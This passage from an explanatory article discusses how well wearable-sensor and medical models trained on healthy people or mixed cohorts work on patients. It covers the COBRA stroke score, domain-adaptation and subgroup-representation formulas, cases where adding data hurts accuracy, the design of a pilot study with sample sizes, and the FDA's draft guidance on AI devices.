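Suppose the network's confidence is 0.95 for a reach, 0.85 for a carry, 0.90 for a hand movement and 0.99 for a rest. The score is the average excluding rest, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90. If a patient's values for the three movements are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.55, the score is 0.60.

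Leaving out the moments when the arm was still greatly improved the measure, since even a badly impaired arm can look normal at rest. An earlier study, *Data-Driven Quantitation of Movement Abnormality after Stroke*, had already focused on the same three classes, which makes it less likely that Yu and colleagues chose them only because they gave the best result.

#### Agreement with the clinical assessment

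The team tested the score on 51 stroke patients and the four healthy people left out of training. Its correlation with the Fugl-Meyer score was 0.814 (confidence interval 0.700 to 0.888), compared with 0.774 for a different type of network. For the most regular activity alone, moving objects on a table, the correlation was 0.849, so a short standardized test might be enough.

Age probably doesn't explain the correlation, because the healthy people in the training data averaged 62 years old and the test group averaged 58. In the earlier phone experiment, by contrast, the patients were about 30 years older than the healthy volunteers.

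A correlation of 0.814 still leaves considerable error for an individual. The Fugl-Meyer scores in the test group had a standard deviation of 16.2, so converting the COBRA score to the Fugl-Meyer scale with a straight line would give a typical error of about 9 points (16.2 × √(1 − 0.814²)). Mild impairment covers only 13 points on that scale, from 53 to 65. The conversion would also require patients with known Fugl-Meyer scores, because the COBRA score is only an average probability.

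Yu and colleagues argue that training a model directly on clinical scores would take hundreds or thousands of patients, and that the largest public dataset has 51. This is a good reason to try an approach that needs no patients for training. The main text does not report how well a simple model trained on some of those 51 patients would predict the others' scores, so the accuracy lost by excluding patients from training is unknown.

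#### Other reasons for low confidence

Anything unfamiliar can lower a model's confidence, even if it has nothing to do with the stroke. When the team calculated the score from video instead of motion sensors, the model was less confident about everyone who did the table task with dark objects, which were hard to see. The correlation with the Fugl-Meyer score was 0.615 for everyone together, but 0.679 for people with dark objects and 0.756 for those with light ones.

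Color did not affect the motion sensors, but a loose strap or a painful shoulder could cause a similar problem, because the score does not separate their effects from those of a stroke. A clinic would therefore need data from patients with other conditions before it could interpret a low score in someone with more than one condition. It would also need data from more than four new healthy people to establish the range of normal scores.

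A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong classification. In the earlier hypothetical walking example, the healthy-trained model misclassified both the moderately and the severely impaired patient as standing. The severely impaired patient's value was further from the model's decision boundary, so a typical classifier would be more confident in that error.

The COBRA score has a partial safeguard against this because it ignores moments that the network classifies as still. But if the network mistakes a patient's weakest movements for holding or resting, the score depends on the movements that the stroke affected least. It could then underestimate impairment in the most impaired patients. Only eight of the 51 patients had severe impairment, too few to show whether this happens.

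The score is meant to track recovery, but the study did not test this use. A correlation between patients does not mean that the score changes when one patient improves, as the blood pressure monitor that repeats its calibration showed. Practice could also raise the score if patients learn to do the tasks more typically without regaining strength or control. To test whether the score tracks recovery, researchers would need to record the same patients several times during rehabilitation, with a Fugl-Meyer assessment each time.

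## Deciding which people to record

Most experiments so far used existing recordings. A developer planning a new study has to decide how many patients to record, in which medication states, and how many healthy people to add. Two formulas from learning theory can inform this decision. One gives an upper limit on the error of a model trained on one group and used on another. The other estimates how much recordings from a subgroup improve the model's performance on that subgroup. Both contain constants that have to be estimated from data, so the developer still needs a pilot study.

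### A limit on the error in a new group

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that a model's error on a new group is at most the sum of three quantities: its error on the old group, a distance between the two groups' signals, and the combined error of the best single model for both. In symbols:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, S is the group that supplied the training data, T is the new group, and ε is the share of wrong predictions. Two models of the same type as h may disagree more often in one group than in the other. The half-distance, ½ d, is the largest such difference across all pairs of these models. The term λ is the lowest total error that any one of these models has when its errors on the two groups are added together.

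In the earlier heart-rate example, the rule "79 or above means stress" made no errors on unmedicated people, but the developer then applied it to people whose drug lowered every reading by 10 beats.

- The error on the old group is 0.
- Two thresholds disagree only about readings that fall between them. Four of the ten medicated readings are below 64, and none of the unmedicated ones are. No other range produces a larger gap, so the half-distance is 0.4.
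- The best shared threshold, 74, misclassifies one reading in ten in each group, so λ is 0.2.

The limit is therefore 0.6, which is worse than guessing. The rule's actual error on the medicated group was 0.3.

A developer can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two groups' recordings apart. With equal numbers from each group and an error rate of e, the half-distance is roughly 1 − 2e, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. This estimate tends to be too high in small wearable studies, because a flexible classifier can separate 15 patients from 15 controls just by recognizing individuals.

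The distance reflects signal shift, while link shift appears in λ, which nobody can calculate without labeled recordings from the new group. If the same readings meant calm in one group and stress in the other, the distance could be zero and every model would still fail on at least one group. A developer without labeled recordings from patients therefore can't use the formula to decide whether those recordings are necessary.

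The distance between the groups, the measurable part of the formula, is imprecise when estimated from a sample, so the formula adds an allowance for chance. For a model with a single threshold and 2,000 independent windows from each group, this allowance is about 0.4 at 95% confidence. Windows from one person are not independent, so a real study would need far more windows to get the same allowance.

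Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a few examples from the new group and many from the old one. Pooling gives every recording the same weight, so with 12 patients and 32 controls, the patients would get 27% of the total weight. A developer can give the patients more weight, which reduces the effect of differences between the groups but makes the model depend more on chance features of a small sample. In their experiments on product reviews, an intermediate weight worked better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

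### Dividing 40 patients between two subgroups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error in one subgroup:

error = σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The first term shrinks as the subgroup's sample, n_g, grows, and the second shrinks as the total sample, n, grows, whichever subgroup the extra people belong to. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The other constants set how large the first two terms are and how fast they shrink.

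Suppose a developer can record 40 patients from two subgroups, A and B, and the error in each subgroup is 0.3/√n_g + 0.3/√n + 0.15, where n_g is the number of patients recorded from that subgroup and n is the total. These constants are invented. With 36 patients from A and 4 from B, the error in B is 0.150 + 0.047 + 0.150 = 0.347, or 34.7%.

| Patients from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Average if 90% of users are in A |
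|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 4 | 24.7% | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| 32 and 8 | 25.0% | 30.4% | 25.6% |
| 20 and 20 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |

An equal split raises subgroup A's error by less than 2 points and lowers subgroup B's by more than 8. If only 10% of users belong to B, average error is lowest when B gets about 19% of the places, nearly twice its share of users. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that if the constants are the same in every subgroup, the sample that minimizes average error over-represents small subgroups. But the average barely changes between the first two rows, so a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice that B's error had fallen by 4 points.

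The formula also shows that how much adding patients lowers B's error depends on which group they come from. Starting with 36 patients from A and 4 from B, adding ten from A would lower B's error only from 34.7% to 34.2%, while adding ten from B would lower it to 27.3%.

The split makes little difference when the first term is close to zero. With 0.01 in place of the first 0.3, the 36/4 split gives errors of 19.9% and 20.2%, and the 20/20 split gives 20.0% for both. In that case, the developer should record whoever is easiest to recruit.

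If B has no patients, the first term is 0.3 divided by zero, so the formula cannot predict how well a model trained only on controls will do on patients. Even four patients might be too few, because Rolf and colleagues apply the formula only above a minimum subgroup size, which was between 50 and 2,500 examples in their five datasets.

#### Estimating the constants

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to images, book reviews, student records and census data. In photographs of animals and vehicles, almost all the benefit to a subgroup came from its own examples. In photographs of skin lesions, images from patients aged 55 and over helped the model with younger patients, but images from younger patients helped little with the older group. Transfer can therefore work better in one direction than the other, as it did between medication states in the EEG study.

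The team also tested whether a small first sample could guide further data collection. They took 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, fitted the formula and calculated the best mix for a larger dataset. On average, this plan gave a lower error in the worse-off genre than an equal split or a split that matched the population. But across ten different first samples, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Estimates from 40 patients would probably be even less reliable.

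### Subgroups that a model can do without

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, examined the case that the formula leaves out. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its training data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included no images from that source.

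The team had first trained each of these models on a random sample of the whole dataset, so the models had some exposure to the missing subgroups. The 0% and 100% applied only to fine-tuning. When the team trained models from scratch, the effects were in the same direction but larger.

The distance between the model's internal summaries of two subgroups, after matching examples by label, predicted which subgroups would benefit from a larger share of the training data better than two common rules of thumb. Those rules favor subgroups that were rare in the first round of training and subgroups on which the model did badly. The rare subgroups often gained nothing, and some on which the model did badly also gained nothing. For example, a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even can ignore their color, so it works on digits in a new color, but it has to recognize shapes, so it fails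 on digits it has never seen.

In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by the angle or type of image raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. Similarly, in the freezing experiments, a change of task hurt performance more than a change of medication state. But Alloula and colleagues tested only images and text, and their measure requires labeled examples from both subgroups and tends to exaggerate the separation in small samples. They considered it less reliable for a subgroup of 60 images, and many wearable studies have fewer than 60 patients.

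### How additional data can do harm

Adding training data can increase a model's error, although it never does in the formula of Rolf and colleagues. For example, adding WESAD made stress detectors less accurate on methadone patients. In the sleep experiments, too, the choice of cohorts mattered more than their number.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, explain that adding a new source makes the training set larger, which usually helps, but can also make it less like the people the model will serve. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

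The team then ranked the other hospitals by similarity, using a classifier that distinguished between hospitals' patients, much as in the distance estimate above. One hospital's model had an AUROC of 0.842 when trained only on its own data. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

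This ranking is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, the classifier's score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals, accounting for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex and race did not significantly predict the change, so a similar age and sex profile would have been a weak reason to choose an additional dataset. Results for patient subgroups were erratic, probably because the subgroups were small. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-off subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at another.

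#### When the source gives away the answer

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding training data from a second hospital can harm a model, even when it is tested on patients from both hospitals. The team trained models to detect nine conditions in chest X-rays from four sources, which gave 108 combinations of a first hospital, an added hospital and a condition. They divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the condition, and recorded each model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 43% of combinations, and in 51% when the team kept the total amount of data constant.

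The cause appears to be a shortcut. Suppose two laboratories each supply 100 windows for a stress detector, and 60 of laboratory A's windows are stressful but only 20 of laboratory B's are. A model that recognizes the laboratory can label everything from A "stress" and everything from B "calm", and it will label 140 of the 200 windows correctly without learning anything about stress. It will mislabel every calm window from A and every stressful window from B.

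X-ray models can easily recognize which hospital an image came from. A network could tell two hospitals from two others with 99.6% accuracy using an 8-by-8-pixel patch. In 37 of the 47 cases where adding data did harm, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others.

Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding images until the condition was equally common at both hospitals. This helped in 45 of the 47 cases where additional data had done harm, but training on both hospitals' data then beat training on one hospital's data in only 33 of them. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where additional data had been useful, probably because it discarded data.

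Pooling ON and OFF recordings could create the same shortcut in a freezing detector. Patients freeze more often when OFF, so a model could learn to predict freezing from signs of unmedicated walking, and would then tend to miss episodes in the ON state. For stress, a developer can avoid the problem by giving every group the same tasks for the same length of time, which makes the labels equally common across groups from the start.

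### A pilot that compares the options

A pilot study can measure what the formulas cannot predict. The design below is for a condition, such as stress, that can occur in healthy people and in patients both ON and OFF medication. It uses 75 patients, each recorded once ON and once OFF, and 60 controls. Half of the patients do the ON session first. Everyone does the same tasks with the same sensors for the same length of time.

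The developer divides the patients into five groups of 15, then tests on one group at a time and trains on the other 60 patients. Each training set contains 60 sessions and excludes both sessions from every patient in the group being tested.

| Training set | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Matched | 60 patients in the medication state of the test |
| Cross-state | The same 60 patients in the other state |
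| Control | 60 controls |
| Pooled | 20 patients ON, 20 other patients OFF and 20 controls |

The developer tests all four models on each patient's ON and OFF recordings and reports the results by medication state and by severity. The developer should choose features, alarm thresholds and stopping points without using the test patients' data.

Training one more model on only the 20 matched patients in the pooled set would show whether the other 40 people helped. They did if the pooled model does better than this one. If the pooled model still does worse than the full matched model, it would have been better to fill those 40 places with patients in the right state.

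For freezing or tremor, the developer would drop the control-trained model and use the controls only to count false alarms.

#### How many people to test

The number of test patients needed depends on how much the difference between two models varies from patient to patient. If that difference has a standard deviation of s points, an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap requires about 7.85 × (s/5)² patients. The table uses the usual 5% significance level.

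| Standard deviation of the difference | Patients for an 80% chance | Patients for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 11 |
| 10 points | 31 | 42 |
| 15.5 points | 75 | 101 |
| 20 points | 126 | 168 |

The third row matches the variation in the 2024 freezing study. The patient numbers apply to a single comparison, such as matched versus cross-state training on ON recordings, which the developer should name in advance. Comparing matched training with all three alternatives in both states takes six tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the number of patients needed from 75 to about 116.

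Seventy-five patients would also be enough to show that cross-state training loses less than 5 points, but only if the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 2 points, the developer would need about 210 patients for the same chance of ruling out a 5-point loss.

A developer could start by estimating the standard deviation from 15 patients, but the estimate would be poor. If it were 15.5 points, its 95% confidence interval would correspond to a required sample of about 40 to 190 patients. Longer recordings can reduce the number of patients needed, because some of the variation is noise in each patient's score. If a patient freezes only five times, for example, one missed episode lowers that patient's detection rate by 20 points.

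### What the US regulator asks for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives draft, non-binding recommendations to companies that want to market AI devices in the United States. According to the law firm Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), companies should use representative data to develop, test and monitor a device. MedTech Dive reports that, as a starting point, the agency wants the validation data to adequately represent the intended users.

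The FDA recommends that a device's labeling describe the development data, including its sources, study sites, sample size and demographics. Companies should also give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and report results for important subgroups. The FDA's examples include subgroups based on sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, study site and recording equipment. They don't include medication state, but a company could reasonably add it for a drug that changes the signal. The labeling should also state known limitations, such as having few training patients with a rare form of a disease.

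Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, stated the expectation more strongly, telling MedTech Dive that developers must train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended users and should validate them in that population. By that standard, a company that trained a patient monitor only on healthy people would have to justify the choice, even if the monitor worked well in patients.

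The recommendations could still change. The final version was a second-tier item on the FDA's list for fiscal 2026. It is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
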